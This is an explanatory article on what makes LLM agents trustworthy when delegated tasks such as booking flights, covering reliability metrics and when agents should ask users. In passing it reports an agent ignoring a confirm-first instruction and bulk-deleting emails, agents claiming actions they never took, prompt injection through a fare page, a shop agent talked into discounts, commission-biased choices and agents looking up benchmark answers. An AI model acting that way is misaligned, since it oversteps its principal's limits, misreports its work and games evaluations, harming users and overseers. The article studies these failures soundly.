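# Trustworthy LLM agents that act for people and organisations online

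## Delegating a task to an LLM agent, and what trust in it requires

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a stretch of text continues. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. People use LLM agents to book travel, buy goods, sort mail and write software, and companies use them to serve customers and place orders. In each case, someone gives a task, some authority and some private information to software whose steps they mostly won't watch. Researchers who study trustworthy agents ask what that software must be like for this to be reasonable.

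Suppose Maya asks her agent to book a return flight to a conference for at most $600. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, describe how the agent handles such a request. A program passes the model her request together with context: standing instructions, her profile, stored memories and data from third parties. The model returns text, which may contain reasoning, a reply, or a call to a tool. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a browser, a calendar or a payment form. To check Maya's calendar, the model writes a request to read certain dates, the program carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. By repeating this cycle, the agent finds that Maya teaches on Monday morning, searches for fares, asks the airline's own agent a question, fills in the passenger form, pays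 and reports back. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call. Information that should outlast the task, such as Maya's preference for aisle seats, goes into the agent's memory, a store outside the model from which the program can fetch it next time.

Many of the later problems follow from this design. The model receives Maya's words and the airline's words as text in one stream. Because it produces probable continuations, the same request can lead to different steps on different days.

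Maya is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. She is also the user, because she gives the instructions herself. The provider is the company that supplies and runs the agent. The service is the website, merchant or other third party with which the agent deals, here the airline. Maya, the provider and the airline are all legal persons, which means they can hold rights and duties, make contracts and be sued. The agent is not a legal person, so if it buys the wrong ticket, Maya, the provider or the airline must bear the loss. The law of agency has long had to settle who bears such losses when the go-between is human.

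A principal can also be an organisation. A bakery with six employees might let an agent watch the stockroom and reorder flour, boxes and cleaning supplies from three wholesalers. The principal is the bakery, not the employee who set up the agent. If that employee may spend only $2,000 a month, the agent should not be able to spend more on her instructions. Each wholesaler also needs to know whether an order binds the bakery. Stewart Gloster and colleagues expect similar arrangements on a larger scale, with supply-chain agents negotiating prices and delivery terms, and retailers, banks and insurers dealing more with systems that represent customers than with the customers themselves.

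### An old idea that language models revived

The idea of delegating an errand like Maya's to a software agent predates LLMs. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), an article in *Scientific American*, describes an errand that includes nearly everything in Maya's except the airline. Lucy and Pete's mother needs a course of physical therapy, and Lucy instructs her agent from the doctor's office. The web page *Software Agents* reproduces the steps from the article's illustration. The agent looks up the key terms of the request in ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for machines. It collects the treatment details from Lucy's and Pete's computers, then agrees on a fee with a service that finds providers. That service sends out its own agents to read insurers' lists and clinics' sites. Lucy's agent then checks the clinics one by one for a suitable opening and tentatively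 reserves it.

Lucy's agent could work only if insurers and clinics published their pages in a form that machines could interpret. Expectations of agents had exceeded the technology before. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) recalls a 1996 forecast that companies which failed to invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri"; the forecaster conceded three years later that he had assumed too much. The paper finds a boom in Semantic Web research between 2000 and 2010, then a decline. By 2006, Berners-Lee, Nigel Shadbolt and Wendy Hall had to answer critics who called the Semantic Web a failure because the agents had not arrived.

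Language models removed most of the need for preparation. An agent can now work from the page the airline wrote for people, or from a screenshot. In *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents*, Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues (2025) contrast this with older scripts for automating office work, which break when a button moves and cannot handle unfamiliar sites. They still called the 2001 vision unrealised, and networks of agents that deal with one another on behalf of different people are the last of three stages in their plan for achieving it.

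In *Here's Charlie!*, Wright (2024) asks how to build "a trustworthy and reliable network of semi-autonomous agents" that represent individuals and organisations on the Web. "Semi-autonomous" means that an agent consults its user if and only if it lacks the context or confidence to continue alone. Wright sets six requirements for how these agents communicate. They must be able to identify a legal person, find the agent that represents that person, agree on conditions for using data, state where data came from, put facts and agreements into a formal notation, and describe a vague task well enough for another agent to propose something new. In one of his examples, a flight at "10 o'clock" could leave at 10:00 or 22:00, and a formal record of the departure time removes the ambiguity.

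With those six abilities, Maya's agent and the airline's could understand each other and know which claims to believe. Wright built a prototype with several of them, in which written rules check what the model proposes. But the abilities would not make Maya's agent a good one. It could identify the airline, exchange signed data and record the fare correctly, and still choose the flight that paid its provider the highest commission. Trust therefore needs a wider list of requirements, but we first need to draw a distinction.

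### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on an agent, while trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on it. Designers can increase trust without making the agent more trustworthy, for example by giving it a friendlier voice. Users can also trust an agent more or less than its properties justify.

Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, trusted an LLM agent too much. Stewart Gloster and colleagues report that she gave it access to her mailbox and explicitly told it to confirm before acting. The mailbox was very large, and as the agent worked through it, it stopped following the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. Yue had relied on an instruction where she needed a technical restriction on what the agent could do.

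The opposite error is called algorithm aversion. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic finding that people who see an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to rely on it, even where it continues to do better than humans. If Maya's agent once picked a bad connection, and she has since spent her evenings booking flights herself, with more mistakes than the agent would make, she trusts it too little. If the agent were worse at booking flights than she is, refusing to rely on it would not be an error.

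Adolfsson (2026), in *Fostering Appropriate Trust in Agentic Chatbots for Enterprise Use*, found something similar among business customers. He built a chatbot for a platform on which companies rent out and book office space, and tested it in interviews and live trials with the people who run those bookings. Failure on a basic lookup damaged users' trust in the chatbot more than success on a hard question could repair it. This was a small study of one product, but the reaction makes some sense, because users can check the easy answers and not the hard ones, so they judge the chatbot by the easy ones. That is sound practice with a human assistant, but a language model's errors do not always fall where a person would find the task difficult, so judging it this way can lead users to trust it too much or too little.

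### Seven requirements

To deserve Maya's reliance, her agent first needs *competence*, which means completing the task correctly and consistently. It fails if it books a flight for the wrong month or reports a booking that the airline never confirmed.

*Obedience to scope* is a separate matter. Scope is the set of actions, data and spending that the principal has authorised. An agent exceeds it by buying a $640 fare, even an excellent one, or by adding a hotel because conference guests usually want one. This is true even if Maya likes the room, and she may not. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted an agent's overstepping even when they rated its final output a success.

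Maya's instructions will have gaps. Suppose the only flight under $600 leaves at five in the morning and lands after the opening session. *Knowing when to ask* means that the agent asks her before buying that ticket, but doesn't ask about the meal. It should ask enough to avoid buying things on a guess, but not so much that Maya ends up doing the task herself. Under Wright's rule, whether the agent asks depends on context and confidence, but the rule leaves out how serious a mistake would be. Even a fairly confident agent should ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

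*Resistance to outsiders* means that the agent treats text from anyone except its principal as information, never as an order. If a fare page contains a line telling agents to select the premium ticket, and Maya's agent selects it, the page's author has taken control of her errand. This is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction from its principal. Outsiders can also haggle, which is a greater danger to the bakery than hidden text. Wheeler and colleagues mention an early trial in which an agent ran a small store for a month. It invented payment details, priced goods below cost, and gave unwarranted discounts to anyone who talked it into them.

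*Confidentiality* requires that the agent reveal only what the task needs, and only to those who need it. The airline needs Maya's name and perhaps her passport number, but not her calendar. The calendar shows that she has a clinic appointment and can fly only on Thursday, and the airline could use this information in ways she would not welcome.

*Loyalty* means that the agent serves its principal when her interests conflict with those of the provider or the service. Suppose two flights suit Maya equally well, at $430 and $590, and the agent books the $590 one, which earns the provider a commission. The date is right, the price is under her limit and the airline has confirmed, so she would see nothing wrong in her inbox. Berners-Lee (2017) put loyalty before everything else. *Charlie works for Bob* imagines a man, tired of assistants that all seem to work for somebody else, who gives Charlie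 far more of his data only because Charlie works for him. Berners-Lee's company, Inrupt, now uses the name for a product, which *Meet Charlie* describes as a personal agent "entirely on your side" that disguises personal details before they reach a commercial model.

The last requirement is *answerability*, which means that someone can establish what the agent did and on what grounds, and that someone is responsible for correcting any mistakes. If the only record of a wrong booking is the agent's own summary, Maya cannot show whether the mistake was hers, the provider's or the airline's.

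Most of these requirements are old duties. Competence, scope, confidentiality, loyalty and answerability come from what a lawyer or an estate agent owes a client: care and skill, obedience to instructions, discretion, loyalty and an account of the work. Berners-Lee made the same comparison when he told Fortune (2023) that Charlie would legally work for its user just as an agent or a lawyer does. Resistance to outsiders comes from computer security. Human agents deal with swindlers too, but they don't mistake a line in a brochure for an order from the client. Knowing when to ask comes from both traditions. A good clerk telephones the client when unsure, and a well-designed machine hands control to a person when its measured uncertainty passes a threshold. Bonatti and colleagues give a very similar list for personal agents and add a limit on loyalty, that the agent should not break the law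 for its user, for instance by evading tax.

LLM agents differ from human agents in how their duties can be enforced. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose their licence, reputation and money. An LLM agent has none of these to lose, so either engineers must build the duties into it or a legal person behind it must bear them. Safety engineering also requires a different kind of evidence. A court considers whether a human agent took reasonable care on one occasion, while an engineer needs to know how many bookings out of a thousand an LLM agent gets wrong.

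Users' complaints provide some evidence of how agents fail the people they act for. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents that departed from what the user expected. This identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The largest was running on without progress (15.4%). Others included ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%), reporting actions that the agent never took (10.3%), acting outside the task (7.5%) and exposing information (2.5%). Complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking (4.2%) outnumbered complaints about needless questions (1.2%).

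These are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, and they do not show how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked their ranking by showing written scenarios to 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five categories. The ranking of failures these users had met bore no relation to the ranking on Reddit. The users also judged the more serious failures to be harder to notice. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information reported having experienced it, though others may have experienced it without knowing. None of the 23 categories covers hostile text from outsiders or an agent that favours its provider. This may be because people post about failures they can see, and someone in Maya's position, who cannot see the $430 flight, would not know to complain.

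### Why people delegate, and why they hold back

The largest body of testimony concerns AI in general. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". It then sorted the answers, counting every concern each person raised. Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%); 13.1% raised surveillance and privacy. Elsewhere in the interviews, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, while 22% valued AI's help in making them. About four in five of the 37% had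 seen the problem first-hand.

The respondents were active users who already found the product worth having, and they talked about hopes before fears, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. They do show that familiarity has not removed the worry. One American respondent described a "permanent 'fact-check tax'" on assistants that sound sure and are often wrong. The burden of checking is heavier with an agent than with a chatbot, because a chatbot's false statement has no effect until a reader believes it, while an agent's wrong booking takes effect without that step.

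Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, giving each of them one scenario from each of nine areas of life. For the main question, respondents were told to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, and were asked "how much of the task would you want it to do?" They answered on a scale from none (0) to the entire amount (4). The mean was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health (1.51). Even for travel, only 21.1% chose the entire amount. Across all areas, people trusted an AI agent less (3.02 on a scale of 1 to 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI together (3.43).

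Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of the wish to delegate. Each additional point of trust was associated with about half a point more willingness to delegate, with other factors held equal. People who expected greater savings or had already used AI for the same task also wanted to delegate more, while those who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Privacy concern did not predict the wish to delegate once the model included the other factors. Confidentiality may still matter to these people, because someone who fears for her data may already have given the agent a lower trust rating. All the answers came from one questionnaire completed in one sitting, so these associations do not establish causation.

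In their own words, respondents often asked for an agent that does the preparation but leaves the commitment to them. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and make it their central finding. Their count supports it less strongly than the quotations do, because only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right of review, approval or override, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. However, the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people may not mention a veto they take for granted.

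Many people want to keep a veto when an agent spends their money, but how many say so depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gartner, a research firm, asked 322 US consumers in January 2026 whether they would let AI make the purchase decision. According to IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026), at most 11% would, in cheap categories such as household supplies, where 31% would let it narrow the choices. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* gives 6% for purchases that an agent makes on its own, though more than half would let it search and compare. Yet Croud, a media agency, announced that 69% of more than 2,000 US consumers would let AI buy something without their approval of the transaction. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* notes that Croud commissioned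 the survey itself and disclosed neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error.

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because a shopper can refuse to let software decide what she buys and still be happy for it to reorder the same detergent every month without a prompt. She still decides what to buy when it reorders, and gives up only the click. Questions about trust in the abstract are even less useful. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (Hale, 2026) covers research from the consultancy Accenture in which 74% claimed to trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, while about one in ten trusted agents to complete a transaction without approval.

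People's hesitation to delegate depends largely on the conditions. In a survey of 2,299 US adults in November and December 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI*, most respondents had at least some interest in handing over purchases and bills. The nearer the agent came to the checkout, the more they wanted familiar banks and cards and the ability to approve, reverse or override what it did. Experience explains some of that caution. In a second Gartner survey, of 846 US consumers, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it gave them, IT-Online reports.

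The products on sale in 2026 stay close to those conditions. Consumer agents can compare goods, fill a basket and pay. Amazon's assistant can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. It can also place orders with other merchants. Target, which sells through Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, still has the shopper confirm each purchase, according to ConsumerAffairs.

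## Doing the task correctly every time

Suppose a provider advertises that its agent gets 90% of bookings right, and Maya flies to five conferences a year. If each booking succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all five go right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At least one trip therefore goes wrong in about two years out of five. The same arithmetic applies within a single booking. Reading the calendar, searching, comparing fares, filling in the form and paying may take twenty steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all twenty right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

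Both calculations assume independence, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, but real failures often occur together. If Maya always leaves from a small airport whose website the agent misreads, her five bookings will tend to fail together. Within one booking, if each of twenty steps has a 1% error rate, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 99%, if all twenty steps always fail in the same runs. The error rate may also change during a run. An agent that misreads Thursday as Tuesday in the calendar will search for the wrong day and buy the wrong ticket. If it picks the wrong month but notices on the results page and goes back, the error does not affect the booking.

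The average also doesn't show which tasks fail, which matters most to someone who delegates the same task repeatedly. The bakery's agent, for example, reorders the same flour every week. A 90% success rate across all the provider's customers could mean that every order has a one-in-ten chance of failing, so only 59% of bakeries get through five weeks without a mistake. Or it could mean that the agent always succeeds for nine bakeries in ten and always fails for the tenth. In that case 90% get through the five weeks, and the owners of the rest notice the problem at once and go back to ordering by telephone.

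Researchers therefore run an agent several times on each task. One measure is pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains how to estimate pass^k from c successes in N runs, by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the successes by the number of ways to choose k of the runs. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. A different measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the same runs give an estimate of 1 for pass@2. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but Maya needs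 pass^k because she can't buy five tickets and keep the right one.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Even pass^k measures only repeated runs under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a broader approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers judge a system by how its behaviour varies and how it fails, as well as by how often it works. The paper divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

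*Consistency* means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The main metric is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task that it solves half the time scores 0, and one that it always or never solves scores 1, because the metric measures consistency, not success. Other metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money used across runs.

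*Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues use three disturbances: tools that fail or time out, format changes such as 14:00 becoming 2:00 PM, and requests reworded without changing their meaning.

*Predictability* concerns the agent's stated confidence that it has done the task correctly. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the agent's actual success rate. To measure it, researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence and compute

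calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − mean confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of tasks in a group and N the number overall. Say an agent gives 90% confidence to ten bookings and gets seven right, then gives 60% to ten others and gets six right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so it scores 0.9.

An agent could be perfectly calibrated by giving 80% confidence to every booking and getting 80% of them right, but Maya would not learn which ones to check. For that she needs discrimination, which compares every success with every failure:

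discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs of one success and one failure

Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues' overall measure of predictability is the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

*Safety* has a narrow meaning here: how often the agent breaks rules during a legitimate task, and how much damage that could do. Compliance is the share of tasks in which it broke no rule. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it broke one, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

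safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

On τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962. Despite this high score, the agent broke a rule in about one task in sixteen, and the average severity of these violations was above medium. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would let good behaviour on most tasks offset a rare disaster.

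### What the experiment found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and a run succeeds only if the airline's database ends in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as an error, which distorts measured accuracy and makes an agent that was rightly confident look overconfident.

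Each model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could. In further runs, they reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another LLM checked the record for broken rules.

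Accuracy climbed steadily over the period. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The team publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and three of the tracker's pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how unevenly the metrics moved:

| τ-bench, 26 tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
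|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Claude 3 Haiku looks almost as consistent as GPT-5.5 because it fails most tasks every time. Outcome consistency therefore means little to a user without accuracy. A task loses 0.64 points if one of its five runs has a different result from the others, and 0.96 if two do, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 implies that between 18% and 27% of tasks had different results across runs.

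Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to reach a solution.

Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Rewording the task caused more problems, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96, and it lowered performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline request in τ-bench leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, but an agent that reads an open question in GAIA slightly differently can end up running a different search.

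Calibration improved most and now reaches 0.93 for the best agent. Discrimination lies between 0.54 and 0.75. Discrimination has not improved noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. However, the top agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA reaches 0.80. Newer models also break fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation is still getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer paid.

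Older figures from this project may be unreliable. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, gave outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, but the original formula wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero. The team corrected the formula after readers reported the mistake. The team also found that agents were looking up GAIA's answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and it blocked those sites.

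Rabanser and colleagues note that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do, that they ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the program around the model), and that they relied on an LLM to judge safety. Running the agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be in use. Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample, and repeating the tasks does not make up for that. Milletarì and Kundu show why with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The standard error of the average success rate was 0.073, but an analyst who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reported 0.025.

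### Whether better models will remove the problem

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they fail. If a model fails on a fixed set of tasks, its owner can find those tasks and avoid giving them to it, which is impossible if the failures change from day to day. Waiting for more accurate models might seem to be enough, because a model that always succeeds is consistent by definition and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

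The objection is stronger than this reply allows, because high accuracy guarantees high consistency even when an agent is not perfect. By the team's own formula, an agent with average accuracy a scores at least (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) adds direct evidence from running two models three times each on root-cause analysis, in which an agent works out why a system failed. Almost all of the stronger model's benefit was reliability. It raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

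Results for the newest models are less encouraging, at least on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents on difficult programming tasks, with five runs per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in slightly more runs than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (26.6% against 23.4%) and solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36). But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 9. A user who needs a single attempt to be right would therefore have picked the wrong model by comparing averages. Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, had the least consistent results on individual tasks, but its overall score varied the least between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

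Other tests also show that greater capability has not made recent models consistently correct. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents reconstruct circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins, GPT-6 Astra passed between 27.8% and 38.9% of 18 tasks in both of two runs, depending on the setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33.3%. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), two models drew up a research plan thirty times from the same document. The newer Claude Fable 5's plans were about as consistent with one another as those of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *NIBench* (2026), on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate, with 29 misjudgements each, but 18 of Claude Opus 5.5's were too certain and 22 of GPT-6 Astra's were too cautious.

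None of these studies repeats the Princeton protocol or covers flight booking. Together, they suggest that better models become dependable first on tasks they already handle well. Booking Maya's return flight may soon be one of these tasks. But as agents improve, users will also give them harder errands, and on those an agent's average success rate will still be a poor guide to whether its next run will succeed.

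### What helps now

Repetition helps when the repeated step has no effect on the outside world. Maya's agent can read the fare rules three times and take the majority answer, but it must pay only once. If each reading is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, using three times the compute. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses a similar vote over four runs when LLMs grade research, and notes that a grader's results can be consistent across runs yet differ from experts' judgments. The assumption of independent errors is again doubtful. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a vote among copies of one model improves accuracy less than the calculation above suggests.

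Disagreement between an agent's runs of the same task is a useful warning of errors. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks that required tools. When an agent's repeated runs used much the same tools in the same order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they did not. Differences in the details passed to the tools had no clear effect on correctness. A provider can compare runs this way during testing without knowing the right answers.

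Ordinary code can check some results outright. Before payment, a short program can compare the name, route, dates and total on the airline's form with Maya's request, and afterwards it can look for a booking reference in the airline's reply. Wrong amounts are the most common violation on τ-bench, and conventional software compares amounts without error. Such a program catches only what someone thought to specify, so it would accept a connection that no sensible traveller would choose. Rabanser and colleagues say it is an open question how much assurance these checks provide when wrapped around a larger agent, and at what cost.

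Agents are probably also more reliable on narrower tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and 0.61 on GAIA's open web tasks. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so narrowness may not explain the whole gap. Still, the bakery would do better with an agent that can reorder twelve known products than with one told to keep the kitchen supplied.

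Providers can also train for dependability. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that makes successful behaviour more likely. The average success rate rose in all five business settings they tested, by 4 percentage points in retail and by 14.5 in banking support, where it went from 47.9% to 62.4%. When each model had twenty attempts at a task, the two were almost equally likely to solve it at least once. The training apparently made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. However, the observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, though some of those falls must be due to chance.

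An update that improves an agent's average performance can therefore still spoil the one order the bakery depends on. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change of model, prompt or tool and retesting whatever it affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial into real use, with higher minimums where nobody reviews its work. They point out that coding assistants spread despite their errors because a programmer reads the output before it is used. The shops that ask customers to confirm each purchase also rely on a person to check the agent's work.

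A high threshold takes many tests to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent gets at least 99% of bookings right, a provider must test it on about 300 different bookings and see no failures.

Even then, the provider has learned how the agent handles bookings in general, but not whether it will get Maya's right. The agent's own confidence is still a weak guide. GPT-5.5 had a discrimination score of 0.72 on τ-bench, which means that when one task succeeded and another failed, it was at least as confident about the failed one 28% of the time. It also gave those ratings after finishing, when Maya's ticket would already be paid for.

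## Deciding when to ask the user

Wright's rule is that an agent should ask the user when it lacks context or confidence, so it has to judge whether it knows enough before it acts. In his prototype, Jun's agent arranges a meeting with Nigel's, and the agents consult their users at fixed points. Jun must allow her agent to share her calendar, unless she already has. Nigel must confirm that he accepts Jun as an authority on her own calendar, and must approve the proposed time. Jun's agent then accepts the meeting automatically if nothing in her diary clashes with it.

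Asking the user at fixed points suits scheduling, where the steps are predictable and a mistake usually requires no more than an apology by email. For other tasks, the agent needs a way to measure its confidence and to decide how much confidence is enough, given how serious a mistake would be.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory treats a question as a purchase. The agent spends some of the user's time and gets information in return, so it should ask only if the information is worth more than the time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, trace the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. The most that an answer can be worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

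EVPI = Σₛ p(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is something the user might want, p(s) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and a is an action the agent could take. U(a, s) is the value of a to the user, in dollars, if she wants s. The first term is the average value if the agent learns s before choosing, and the second is the highest average value it can get by choosing now. If c is the cost of interrupting the user, the agent should ask when EVPI > c.

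Suppose Maya's conference runs over two weekends and she hasn't said which she will attend. The agent estimates an 80% chance that she will attend the first and a 20% chance that she will attend the second. Answering a question takes attention that she values at $5, and a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong weekend would lose her $300. If the agent buys now, it should choose the first weekend, with an expected loss of 0.2 × $300 = $60. Asking first avoids that loss, so the answer is worth $60 and the agent should ask. If the airline changes tickets for $10, the expected loss is only 0.2 × $10 = $2, which is less than the $5 of attention, so the agent should buy without asking.

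The agent is 80% confident in both cases, so no single confidence threshold gives the right decision each time. If asking costs c, a wrong choice costs L and a right one costs nothing, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − c/L. This threshold is 98.3% for the nonrefundable ticket, so the agent should ask. For the ticket with a $10 change fee it is 50%, and the agent never needs to ask because the likelier of two options always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

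This calculation depends on accurate estimates. An agent that claims 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time will estimate the expected loss at $3 instead of $60 and buy without asking. EVPI also assumes a clear and correct answer, so a vague reply such as "the usual one" is worth less. The cost of asking, c, should include delay. If Maya is teaching and the fare will probably rise by $40 before she sees the message, the question costs $45. If Maya can't be reached, the agent might instead buy a fully refundable ticket, which would limit the expected loss to $40 if it costs $40 more.

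### Measuring doubt about the request

An agent's confidence can be low for reasons that call for different responses. If a customer says "find me a shirt", the agent may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts, or because the customer hasn't given a size. Only the missing size is a reason to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty ranges from 0 (everything relevant is stated) through 0.5 (at least one detail is open) to 1 (critical details are missing), and the agent must ask if it is 0.5 or higher.

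More sophisticated measures include the probabilities a model gives its own words, comparisons between several runs of the same step, and a second model trained on labelled examples. Matsnev argues that few people who build on commercial models can use these measures, because providers withhold the model's internals, repeated runs cost too much in a long task, and labelled examples are scarce.

He tested five models on a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the requests. On average, separating the two numbers raised F1 by about 0.28 over a single confidence rating. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it caught. The results varied widely. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked a question in the household, the request was incomplete 94% of the time, but the model caught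 only 48% of the incomplete requests. In the shop, the figures were 27% and 11%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests caught in the household from 48% to 4%.

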